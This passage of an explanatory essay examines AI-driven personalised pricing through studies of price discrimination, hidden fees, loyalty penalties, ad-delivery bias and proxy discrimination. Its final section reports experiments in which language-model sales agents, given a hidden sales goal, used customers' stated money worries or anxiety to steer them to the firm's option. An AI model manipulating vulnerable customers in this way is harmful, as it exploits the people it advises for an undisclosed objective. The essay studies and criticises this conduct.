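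Liftago's customers lost much more at an earlier step of the simulation, when the app took over pricing from the competing drivers but did not yet personalise it. Consumer surplus fell by a third, and the share of requests that ended in a ride dropped from 63 to 47 per cent. Personalised prices raised that share only to about 51 per cent, so they let in some of the riders whom the app's uniform pricing had shut out.

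Buchholz and colleagues also simulated an app that charged more for a faster pick-up but had no data on the rider's history. Consumer surplus rose by nearly 2 per cent compared with uniform pricing, and Liftago also earned slightly more. The health shop could similarly publish a charge for next-morning delivery. Customers in a hurry would all pay the same extra amount, whatever they had said about their pain.

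### How much the seller can know

Defenders point out that real sellers are far from knowing the most each buyer would pay. At ZipRecruiter, personalised prices based on all the available answers would earn only 30 per cent of the profit that a seller with perfect knowledge could make.

Better data can narrow that gap. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) cites a 2020 estimate by the economist Benjamin Shiller that Netflix could have raised its profit by about 13 per cent by basing prices on people's web browsing. Demographic information alone would have added very little.

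The FTC concludes from the limited research so far that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. The ZipRecruiter results only partly support this. Dubé and Misra tested 62 combinations of data types the company might use, and every one left customers as a group worse off than the $327 price. But giving the company more data sometimes reduced the loss. Customers lost almost $1 less each, on average, when prices depended on company type, number of jobs and employee benefits than when they depended on benefits alone. A ban on certain kinds of data could therefore make customers worse off if the seller kept personalising prices with the rest.

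### What rivals can do

Personalised pricing can benefit customers when shops compete, because a rival can use it to make a customer a better offer. Suppose a brace costs each of two shops $20 to supply, and a customer values the first shop's brace at $70 and the second's at $60. Both shops know this. The second shop will go as low as $20 to win her, which would give her a surplus of $40. To match that surplus, the first shop can charge no more than $30. In the model Rhodes and Zhou use, each customer ends up as well off as if she had bought her second choice at cost.

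If the second shop cannot deliver by morning, its brace may be worth nothing to her, and the first shop can charge the full $70. Other customers can still shop around, but that does not protect her, because the shop no longer has to offer her the price it offers them.

Rhodes and Zhou find that the effect of personalised pricing on customers as a whole depends on how many people would buy if each firm charged a single price. If everyone would, personalised pricing lowers firms' profits and raises total consumer surplus, provided that customers with a weak preference between firms outnumber those with a strong one. (Formally, the distribution of preferences must be log-concave, as many common distributions are.) Customers who see two products as close substitutes pay less, while those who strongly prefer one may pay more.

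Personalised pricing can instead raise profits and harm consumers as a group if many people would not buy at a single price. In one example with two firms, it started to raise profits once single prices shut out about 11 per cent of customers, and started to harm consumers as a group at about 18 per cent. Between those points, firms and consumers both gained. With other assumptions about what people would pay, the harm began at 24 or 29 per cent.

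This makes the access and competition arguments hard to combine. The access argument is most persuasive when a single price leaves many people out, but competition does least to stop firms from keeping the gains in those same markets. Sales and total surplus still go up, as Varian's test suggests, but consumers as a group can end up with less. Rhodes and Zhou assume that firms know customers' preferences perfectly, so real firms would probably leave the new buyers somewhat more of the gains.

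In some markets, one firm has rich data and its rivals have very little. Rhodes and Zhou give the example of Amazon and the small retailers that sell through its site. In their model, the firms without data set their prices first, and the firms with data then make personal offers. When costs are low and most people buy, this arrangement can be worse for consumers than if every firm personalised or none did. The firms with data use low offers to win some customers who would have preferred a rival's product, and charge more to customers who are unlikely to leave. When costs are high and few people buy, the same arrangement is better for consumers than if all firms personalised but worse than if none did.

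Over time, high profits may attract new firms. Rhodes and Zhou show that under personalised pricing a new firm earns exactly what it adds to total surplus, so the number of firms that enter is best for society as a whole. Consumers then do better than under uniform pricing, as long as enough firms enter to compete the profits away. New firms could eventually help people who need a brace urgently, if a second shop found it worth offering next-morning delivery.

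### Whether paying more means gaining more

All of these results measure benefit by willingness to pay. A man who can spare only $30 for a brace can add no more than $30 to the total, however much his back hurts. Severe pain is also counted as a large gain from buying. At the single price in Example A, distressed visitors had an average surplus more than ten times that of ordinary visitors because they needed the brace so badly.

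Economists who defend personalised pricing can reply that a dollar need not count equally for every customer. Dubé and Misra also tried two measures that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. Compared with the $327 price, personalised pricing without a cap improved the milder measure by 1 per cent and the stronger one by 39 per cent. The extra weight seems reasonable at ZipRecruiter, since the customers who gained tended to be small companies hiring part-time staff.

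The same approach gives a strange result for the health shop in Example A. The milder measure is a geometric mean, which for two groups is the square root of the product of their surpluses. Applied to the average surpluses, it rises from about $4.23 to $5.16 when the shop starts charging people in pain $60. They count as the better-off group, so taking money from them looks like a step towards equality. Weighting the measure by income or health would avoid this mistake, but would require information that purchases do not provide.

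When firms compete, personalised pricing may lower the prices rich customers pay. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, customers who value both firms' products highly pay less under personalised pricing because the firms compete hard for them, and these may well be the richest customers.

### The minority who pay more

In both studies, more buyers gained than lost, at least against the benchmarks the researchers chose. Total consumer surplus still fell because the buyers who lost did so by larger amounts, like the distressed visitors in Example A.

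Defenders answer that a single price also hurts the people who see it and leave. These people are easy to overlook because they never appear in the sales records. Defenders can also point to the $499 cap at ZipRecruiter, which removed most of the loss to customers and still left the company with higher revenue. Dubé and Misra do not claim that other firms would adopt such a cap. ZipRecruiter's managers wanted one partly because they feared that higher prices would create ill will, and a seller whose customers never compare prices has less reason to fear that.

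It also matters who makes up the minority that pays more. At ZipRecruiter, larger employers with full-time staff and generous benefits were the most likely to pay more, and few people would worry about charging them extra. Neither study looked at customers who were ill or in debt. Dubé and Misra call for research on consumer goods and on buyers with different incomes.

### Buyers who do not know what they are paying

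Economists usually treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer gained from it, which makes sense only if the buyer knew the price. In Example B, most buyers lost money because they underestimated the later charges. This kind of loss could not show up in the two studies, because ZipRecruiter's customers saw the monthly price before they paid and Liftago's riders saw an expected fare before they chose a car.

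Competition also works less well when customers cannot compare offers. Rhodes and Zhou assume that customers see every firm's price before they choose. The FTC points out that people who do not know a price is personalised have no reason to try private browsing or look for a shop that charges everyone the same. At ZipRecruiter, a business had to complete the registration form to get a quote, so Dubé and Misra expected most customers would never learn that others paid different prices. They saw this as one reason customers would keep answering the form truthfully.

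A buyer's AI agent could do some of the comparing, but it may turn down good offers as well as bad ones. In Xie's model, the buyer's agent will not pay above a limit based on its estimate of what the product is worth. If the seller's agent has a higher estimate, the agents can fail to agree even when both follow the same rule about how much of the gain from the sale the buyer should keep.

Defenders can fairly say that hidden charges are a separate problem, since a shop with one price for everyone can hide fees too. Either shop could fix this by showing the full cost before the customer pays. That would probably have helped the man who had missed his rent, because he misjudged the total. The woman with back pain knew what her brace cost. Learning that other people had paid less would have helped her only if another seller could have delivered one by morning.

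## The case that the wrong is taking advantage of people in difficulty

Some people who accept personalised pricing still object to prices that depend on a customer's mistakes. Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor at Harvard, thinks a shop can reasonably charge some customers more because they are richer or like the product more, since this lets others buy at a price that suits their means and tastes. But in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), he says the harm is "significantly larger" when people pay more only because they have a greater cognitive bias.

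Suppose two customers of the health shop would each pay up to $60 for a bottle of joint supplements. The bottle is worth $60 to the first. The second has misread the evidence and will get only $25 worth of benefit. At a price of $50, the first customer gains $10 and the second loses $25. If the shop charged everyone $20, even the mistaken customer would gain $5. Personalised pricing removes that protection, because the more he overestimates the product, the more the agent charges him.

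*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) makes this distinction between buyers. It argues that algorithms that fit prices and products to each person can make markets more efficient when buyers are well informed, but can harm buyers who lack information or judge badly. *Algorithmic Harm* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2025) gives two examples of bad judgement, unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term. The man who missed a rent payment may have shown both, if he looked only at the first instalment and assumed he would pay the others on time.

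The woman with back pain made no such mistake, so an objection to how the agent treated her has to be based on her urgent need and her lack of alternatives.

### Finding the moment of weakness

People who usually choose well can choose badly when they are tired or upset. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) argues that a firm with enough data can find those moments, or even cause them. The article builds on 1999 work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who used the term "market manipulation" for companies exploiting their customers' mental limitations, an idea Calo sums up as "nudging for profit".

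One marketing study reported that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at such "prime vulnerability moments". Other researchers developed persuasion profiling, which identifies what kind of pitch persuades each person. A customer who tends to follow the crowd sees toothpaste advertised as "best selling", while one who worries about missing out sees "while supplies last".

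Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, and Calo accepts that not every impulse purchase threatens it. He therefore defines it narrowly, as a customer's capacity to act in their own interest. On this definition, almost anyone can be vulnerable for a short time, and an agent that learns by trial and error can find those times without any psychological theory.

### Why competition may leave hidden charges in place

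In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson showed why a company may not win customers by exposing a competitor's hidden charges.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think about extras when they book spend $20 on parking, phone calls and the like, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. If all guests are like this, competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. A rival could offer a $100 room with free extras and warn people about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, with inconvenience worth perhaps $10 to her. The rival has taught her how to get a better deal from its competitor, an effect Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

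Now suppose that 60 per cent of guests are careless and the rest are careful. Competition sets the room price at $88. Careless guests pay $108 with extras, while careful guests pay $88 and put up with $10 of inconvenience. The hotel makes $8 on each careless guest and loses $12 on each careful one, so it breaks even. Careful guests do slightly better than they would at an honest hotel charging $100, at the expense of careless guests.

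In this model, hidden charges can survive if the share of careless customers is larger than the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge, which here is $10 divided by $20, or half. If only 40 per cent were careless, the room would have to cost $92. Careful guests would then bear a total cost of $102, and the honest hotel could win them over.

Gabaix and Laibson cite a British survey in which about half of bank customers said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. Customers do learn, and their fees tend to fall the longer they stay with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, and firms keep inventing new charges.

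The hotel has to offer careful and careless guests the same cheap room because it can't tell them apart, but an AI agent might be able to. If every hotel had such an agent, competition for careless guests would bring their room price down to $80, and they would pay $100 in total. If only one hotel had one, it could turn away the careful guests and keep the profit from the careless ones.

Huang and Xiao tested the idea that careless customers pay for careful ones in their simulated car-rental market. They gave half of the renters an AI assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra, and tracked the renters who never got one. In a forecast based on this cross-subsidy theory, these renters would pay $3.60 more per day. The actual increase was about 38 cents, too small to distinguish from zero. Sellers raised their daily rates by about $4.40 but also cut the hidden fees, which helped everyone.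 The result may not carry over to real customers, who rarely read contracts.

### Products that look better than they are

An agent can also profit from customers' mistakes by steering them towards particular products. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly chooses which of several products to offer a customer, and at what price. Each product is either good or bad, and some of the bad ones are "glossy", meaning that the customer sees no sign of their poor quality for a time. A back-pain supplement that gives a pleasant feeling of warmth for a few weeks but does nothing for the pain would be glossy.

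The customer knows that glossy products exist but not which ones they are. The longer she goes without bad news about a product, the more confident she becomes that it is good. Without AI, the platform knows no more than she does, but AI lets it use data on similar customers to work out which products will seem glossy to her. She does not realise that it knows this.

The effect on customers depends on how long bad products keep looking good. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns little from these products and guides customers towards better ones, so both sides gain from its extra knowledge. If the gloss lasts a long time, the platform makes more money by offering the bad products, and customers are worse off. A larger range of products then harms customers more, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

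This is a theoretical result, and it depends on customers not suspecting manipulation. If they understood what the platform knew, they could treat an offer of any product other than the one they already thought best as a sign of manipulation. In one possible equilibrium, the platform would then be unable to use its knowledge.

### British insurers and their loyal customers

British home and motor insurers profited for years from customers who did not realise they were overpaying. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), some firms identified customers who were likely to renew and raised their prices every year, a practice known as price walking. Some also made it hard to turn off automatic renewal. The regulator estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price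 for their risk.

The FCA compared what new and long-standing customers paid to insure a typical risk:

| Type of insurance | New customers | Customers of more than five years |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 |

Many customers did not know that insurers did this, and some may have blamed the increases on rising costs across the industry. People who paid high premiums were also less likely to understand insurance products or how renewing affected their price. This suggests that the extra profit came partly from customers' mistakes, although some loyal customers presumably knew about the increases and decided that switching was not worth the trouble.

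Customers who switched or haggled got lower prices, like the careful guests at the hotel. But this took them time, and firms spent heavily to attract them. The FCA estimated that insurers alone spent £2 billion a year on winning business, which customers ultimately paid for through higher prices.

On 1 January 2022, the FCA banned price walking in home and motor insurance, so an insurer can no longer charge a renewing customer more than it would charge an equivalent new customer who bought in the same way. The FCA's own economists, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), found in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* that the average price gap between existing and new home insurance customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17. When the FCA investigated firms that still seemed to charge loyal customers more, it generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation.

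In motor insurance, existing customers are a lower risk on average, so they should pay less than new ones. Before the ban they paid only £20.76 less, and afterwards £109.19 less. During a period of high inflation, prices rose by £111.14 for new customers but only £22.71 for existing ones.

The overall effect on prices is less certain. Chan and colleagues estimated that the reforms lowered the average motor premium by £6.63 from what it would otherwise have been. Over ten years, that would save motorists about £1.6 billion, though the estimates range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. It had also predicted savings of about £1.7 billion on home insurance, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on those prices. The evidence on the quality of the policies was mixed.

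It is clearer that the ban reduced the penalty for loyalty, as an opponent of exploitation would want, than that it lowered average prices. Some regular switchers may have lost out, as the FCA had warned.

### When both sides gain

Many of the loyal policyholders probably still valued their insurance at more than they paid for it, just as the woman valued her brace at more than its price. Philosophers usually define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and many think this can happen even when the person gains. For example, a passer-by who demands a drowning man's house in return for throwing him a rope exploits him, even though the man ends up better off than if he had drowned.

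Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, held that sellers may charge more if they lose something by parting with the goods, but not merely because the buyer badly needs the goods. The seller has done nothing to earn money from the buyer's need. By this standard, the health shop in Example A wrongs customers in pain by charging them $60 for a brace that it sells to others for $40, when supplying them costs the shop no more.

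The philosopher Alan Wertheimer compared the price with what the buyer would pay in a competitive market, where no seller could profit from one person's desperation. If several shops could deliver a brace by morning, the woman would probably pay much less than $60. But each brace costs only $20 to supply, so strong competition might push the price well below $40. If so, the shop is also exploiting its ordinary customers by Wertheimer's test. A critic could instead compare her price with the $40 that other people pay, but the complaint would then be partly about unequal treatment.

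Defenders can answer with what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. The shop had no duty to offer next-morning delivery. If it had never offered it, the woman would have had no brace that morning, and nobody would have accused the shop of wronging her. Selling her one for $60 leaves her better off, so it is hard to see how the sale could be morally worse than not offering the delivery at all.

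But the shop in Example A could make a profit by selling to people in pain at the common price of $47.50, so it did not need to charge $60 to serve them. They are worse off on average at $60 than at the common price. Some go without a brace they would otherwise have bought, and those people gain nothing. The defence would be stronger if the shop needed the extra money to pay for next-morning delivery.

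Wertheimer also distinguished whether a trade is exploitative from whether the law should stop it. A ban that ended next-morning delivery would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

Most buyers in Example B lost money because they misjudged the cost, so we can object to it without a theory of mutually beneficial exploitation. The rest gained overall, but even they paid far more than they had expected.

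### Where to draw the line

Sceptics object that all marketing plays on weakness. Shops charge $9.99 because customers read it as closer to $9 than to $10, and good salespeople have always glanced at a customer's watch before naming a price. Calo replies that a salesperson can study only one customer at a time, and that mass advertising can't adapt to each of the millions of people it reaches. Software can study millions of customers at once and adapt to each of them, which Calo calls the "systemization of the personal".

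Calo thinks the law should intervene only where this kind of personalisation is combined with a clear conflict of interest. A website that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight is helping its customer, but a florist has a conflict of interest if it raises its prices for a woman because it knows she has just had a fight with her spouse. Calo does not accept that this line is too vague for the law to draw, since courts already decide when a contract is "unconscionable" or when influence is "undue".

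This shows that courts can draw such lines, but not where they should draw this one. Buyers always want a lower price and sellers a higher one. A test based on conflict over price would therefore also cover the large employers that ZipRecruiter's model would have charged extra, whom few people would call exploited.

A more precise test is whether the customer would still accept the offer if they understood it. A firm could check this by showing a random sample of customers the full expected cost and seeing how many still buy. In Example B, most buyers would drop out. Many loyal insurance customers would probably also have left if they had known how much less new customers paid.

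But the sale to the woman with back pain would pass this test, because she understood the price and had nowhere else to go. The test also fails for the hotel, since a guest who learns about the hidden charges still prefers the hotel that has them, because the careless guests subsidise her room. So the test has to be applied to the people who pay the charges.

The result also depends on what the customer has to understand. Calo is concerned about methods of persuasion that customers would object to if they knew about them. The woman would surely object if she learned that the agent charged her more because she mentioned pain. But a rich man might object just as strongly to paying more because of his income, and Bar-Gill considers that kind of pricing reasonable.

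If an agent charges more to customers who need something urgently, we could ask whether the extra charge reflects an extra cost. A published fee for next-morning delivery might, but a surcharge added because a customer mentioned being in pain would not. Selective coupons can hide such a surcharge, so an investigator would have to compare what people pay after discounts. But if the agent gives every customer a different price, there may be no ordinary price to compare with.

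Another approach is to ask whom the agent is supposed to serve. Calo points to estate agents who help people buy homes but earn more when the buyer pays more, and notes that some jurisdictions require them to deal fairly with the buyer. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026), an opinion piece by two campaigners, argues that AI shopping assistants should have a legal duty to act in the customer's interest. Such a duty makes most sense for an assistant that shops on the customer's behalf. The health retailer's agent works for the shop, but the woman also asked it for advice. A duty of loyalty could more easily cover its recommendation of an expensive brace, which she relied on, than the price, which she had no reason to think it had set for her benefit.

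## The case that the wrong is discrimination, and why deleting sensitive data does not cure it

The woman with back pain could also complain that other people paid less for the same brace. She can say this even if she made no mistake, and without a theory of fair prices. Her complaint becomes more serious if the people who pay more tend to belong to one group, such as disabled people or an ethnic minority. Each sale may be voluntary and each overcharge small, but the same people may be treated this way by many sellers. Learning to read an instalment plan more carefully would not protect them, because they cannot change the group they belong to.

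### Direct use, proxies and disparate impact

An agent uses a trait directly if it reads in a chat that a customer has multiple sclerosis and raises the price for that reason. If it cannot see the chat, it may still learn that people who have bought grab rails and seat cushions keep buying at high prices, and charge them more. This is proxy discrimination, because the purchases stand in for the illness, and it can happen even if nobody at the shop has thought about illness.

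A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever anyone intended. Proxy discrimination is a method that usually has this result, but a rule based on something that matters to the seller in its own right can have it too. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, cites a 2012 Wall Street Journal examination of online prices at Staples, an office retailer. Staples appeared to set prices by a customer's distance from a rival's shop, and people in lower-income areas saw higher prices as a result. Customers with no rival shop nearby are less likely to go elsewhere, so a seller would have the same reason to charge a rich person in such an area more.

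An outsider who sees only that one group pays more often cannot tell which of these has happened.

### Deleting illness from the health shop's data

Suppose the retailer in Example A deletes every mention of pain or illness from the agent's data but leaves postcodes and purchase histories. The agent finds that visitors with certain combinations of the two tend to be willing to pay more. Of the visitors in pain, 80 per cent have one of these combinations, as do 20 per cent of the ordinary visitors. The most profitable price is now $54.12 for visitors with one of these combinations and $42.61 for everyone else.

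| What the agent can use | Average price shown to visitors in pain | Average price shown to ordinary visitors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own remark about pain | $60.00 | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| Postcode and purchases, right 80% of the time | $51.82 | $44.91 | $6.91 |
| Postcode and purchases, right 95% of the time | $57.50 | $41.50 | $16.00 |
| Nothing about the customer | $47.50 | $47.50 | $0 |

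Deletion closes about two thirds of the gap when the remaining data are right 80 per cent of the time, but only a fifth when they are right 95 per cent of the time. It also makes some ordinary visitors worse off, because someone who once bought heat pads for a parent may now see the higher price.

The shop could delete postcodes too, but the agent would look for another signal, such as the time of day or the delivery option. Deletion works when it removes the information the price depends on and no remaining data can replace it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with AI shopping agents in which blocking non-financial attributes left the gap between richer and poorer users in place or widened it by up to 40 per cent, while blocking the financial attribute largely removed it.

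### Job advertisements that missed some of their audience

Customers can't benefit from a discount they never see, so unequal delivery of offers can have much the same effect as unequal prices. Two 2019 studies examined how online advertisements were delivered unequally.

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) examined an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The advertiser wanted it to reach men and women equally, but men saw it about 20 per cent more often. Advertisers prize younger women as an audience and pay more to reach them, so an algorithm that minimised the cost per view showed the ad to more men.

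On Facebook, a click on the ad cost around 12 cents for either sex, with women's clicks costing only a fraction of a cent more, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. The ad ran in 191 countries. The researchers' slides, *Algorithms overview presentation Fall 2017*, rule out women's readiness to click, their use of the site, and underlying sexism as other reasons men saw the ad more often.

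Tucker also tried the ad on other platforms, and Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes the results from Scientific American. On Google, $181 of advertising bought about 38,000 views by men and 29,000 by women, although the price differed by only a cent. On Twitter, the ad reached more women than men, even though each view by a woman cost more. So a higher price for one group does not always mean that fewer of them see the ad.

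In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) confirmed that cost affects who sees an ad and found a second cause. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55 per cent men at very low budgets to under 45 per cent at high ones. An advertiser with a small budget is more likely to lose auctions for the users other advertisers want most.

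They then ran ads for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that every ad faced the same competition. The ads still reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 per cent Black.

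Facebook's software might have been reacting to who clicked. To test this, the researchers used pictures that were 98 per cent transparent, which looked to people like a blank white square. They aimed the ads at all US users. The audience was about 60 per cent men for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interest, and about 45 per cent men for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically female interest. Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would want to see them.

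Ali and colleagues could study only their own ads, and they had to estimate race from voter records. They do not regard every uneven audience as wrong. Their ad for country music albums reached an audience that was 80 per cent white, which may reflect taste. But someone who never sees an ad for a job or a flat loses an opportunity. A discount on a back brace falls somewhere between these cases.

Facebook had by then agreed, in a legal settlement, to stop advertisers from choosing the audience for housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. This restriction is like deleting illness from the health shop's data. Ali and colleagues point out that the delivery software can still produce the same result, and that broader target audiences give it more influence over who sees an ad.

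### Prices that varied by neighbourhood

In 2015, ProPublica investigated the Princeton Review, which prepares students for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The price of its online tutoring depended on the customer's postcode, with the most expensive package ranging from $6,600 to $8,400. For *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin collected prices for every US postcode and compared them with census data for 26,892 areas.

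Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live where the company charged one of its higher prices. Income does not fully account for this, since the ratio was 2.2 in areas below the national median income and 1.4 in areas above it. One postcode in Flushing, New York, was 70.5 per cent Asian and had a median household income of $41,884, lower than most, yet customers there saw the highest price. The results held when the researchers excluded New York City.

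The Princeton Review replied that its prices reflected local competition and the cost of running its business, since tutors usually live near their students. It added that journalists and Democratic voters were also more likely to face high prices, because many of them live in places like New York. Larson and colleagues used data on race, income and education, so they could not check how much of the price difference came from tutors' pay. The company set its prices by large regions, and there is no sign that an algorithm learned them from customers' behaviour.

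The company's remark about journalists raises a difficulty for critics, because almost any regional price will fall more heavily on some groups than on others. They have to explain why the effect on some groups matters more. One answer is that members of some ethnic groups face disadvantages across many markets because of their ethnicity, which rarely happens to people because they are journalists. Christian Haigh, one of the Harvard students who first noticed the price differences, told ProPublica that they matter little to one person but "can make a big impact to large groups".

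Chicago's ride-hailing fares provide evidence from prices that software did set. The city made the companies publish their fares, and Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. They split neighbourhoods into two groups at many cutoffs, such as 20 or 60 per cent non-white, compared the groups' average fares per mile, and combined the results.

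They measured the differences in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Fares per mile were 0.32 higher for trips ending in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, and 0.28 higher for those with more people below the poverty line. The difference was much larger, 0.69, for neighbourhoods with younger residents, and fares were also higher where more people had gone to college, so the pattern was not simply that poorer people paid more. Fares did not differ significantly with the share of residents who were not US citizens.

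Trips to poorer and less white neighbourhoods took longer per mile, which could explain some of the gap. Demand there was lower, which should have pushed fares down. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that drivers may have avoided these areas, leaving too few cars even to meet the lower demand. They could not test this, because the companies do not publish data on ride requests or driver supply. Taxi fares from the same period showed no significant link with race or poverty.

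Lyft called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said race played no part in its pricing, according to Block Club Chicago (2020). A spokesperson for another company said the analysis may have overlooked trip purpose, time of day and land use. Pandey and Caliskan accept that their findings cannot show what caused the differences. They also had no information about individual riders, so their analysis treats a wealthy visitor and a poor resident travelling to the same street the same way.

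Lyft may well be right that its software ignored race, but that would not refute a claim of disparate impact. The fares were dynamic, so if drivers do avoid a neighbourhood, the fare can rise for everyone who lives there, and deleting riders' personal details would not lower it.

### A target that discriminates

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how an accurate prediction can discriminate by race. The study examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software did not use race. It scored patients by the predicted cost of their care over the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients were the sickest.

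The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the software had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those who qualified, up from 17.7 per cent.

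The software predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including lack of transport, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. The software predicted cost as a proxy for need, which understated the need of people who had received less care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the software would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well.

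The researchers trained new models, without using race, to predict different targets. When a model predicted cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black, and when it predicted active chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent were. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

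The health shop could make the same mistake if it gave its best discounts to the customers it expected to spend most. Suppose disabled customers need braces more than others do but have less money to spend. The agent would give them fewer discounts, and its forecasts of their spending would be correct.

The shop has less reason than the hospital to fix this, though. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients does its job better with the new target, but a shop that wants only profit would lose some of it.

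Obermeyer and colleagues could find the software's bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race, which the software itself did not need. A retailer that deletes such data altogether may still have a price gap but no longer be able to measure it. It could instead keep the data where auditors can use them but the pricing agent cannot, although storing them creates a privacy risk.

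### Costs, poorer customers and fees that everyone pays

Some price gaps between groups reflect differences in cost. When trips take longer, a driver can complete fewer of them, and a higher fare per mile may only make up for the lost trips. A fair comparison would use what the seller keeps after costs, which neither the Princeton Review study nor the Chicago study could measure. The woman with back pain has a stronger complaint, because her brace cost the retailer no more to supply than anyone else's. A difference in cost can also result from earlier unfairness, as it did in the hospital, so it does not always make a price gap fair.

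Equal prices can hurt disadvantaged groups too. At a single price of $47.50, the poorer customers whom the agent would offer a brace for $30 would all go without one. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on US retail chains which found that poorer households pay more when chains set prices nationally.

The Princeton Review's regional prices show how the interests of two groups can conflict. People in high-income areas were about twice as likely as others to face a higher price. A single mid-range national price would probably have saved many Asian families money and cost many poorer families more. Anyone who objects to the regional prices as discrimination has to decide which of these groups to protect.

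An agent can also harm its customers without discriminating. Suppose the health shop made the offer in Example B to every visitor, and they all misjudged the later charges in the same way. Customers would pay the same regardless of disability or race. An auditor who compared the groups would find no gap, even though most buyers would have lost money.

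## Whether AI agents exploit customers when told only to sell

The fourth explanation for what went wrong at the health retailer is that profit per visitor was a bad objective. Software that is good at raising a number will use whatever raises it, including a customer's pain, so whoever chose the number is at fault. On this view, the same agent would have treated the woman with back pain better if the retailer had given it a better goal.

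A rival view is that this account fits older pricing software but not agents built on large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. A bandit algorithm processes only prices and sales, so it has no way to reject a tactic as harmful. Developers train language models to be honest and harmless as well as useful, so an agent built on one might refuse to exploit a customer's illness. The retailer could then give the agent a crude sales target and rely on its training for the constraints the target leaves out.

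Experiments can help separate the two views by comparing how a model treats customers with and without a sales goal. Adding the goal should lead to worse treatment if the objective causes the exploitation, but should make little difference to a well-trained model if good training is enough to prevent it. Researchers usually set the goal by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm writes for the model and customers never see.

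### Customers who say they are anxious or short of money

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, ran the test closest to the health shop. They wrote 540 everyday choices between two options, such as whether an airline customer should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each model for its recommendation on each choice 20 times with no sales goal, and kept the choice only if the model clearly favoured one option. Then they told the model to get the customer to take the other option. A model that had recommended the refund every time now told a customer with little money to take the voucher, and gave the lack of money as the reason.

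Each customer's message had two versions that differed by one sentence. For example, the customer wrote in one that money was extremely tight and in the other that it was not an issue. The researchers counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the firm's option, decide at once or stop asking other people. They did not count sympathy or an explanation of the costs as exploitative.

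The researchers tested 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. Nine models from the open Mistral, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families pushed the firm's option in 13.9 per cent of replies when given no goal and 54.1 per cent when given one. The rate reached 69.3 per cent when the instructions also offered points for success and asked the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Three Gemini models followed the plain goal in 86.5 to 91.4 per cent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the firm's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under any version of the instructions.

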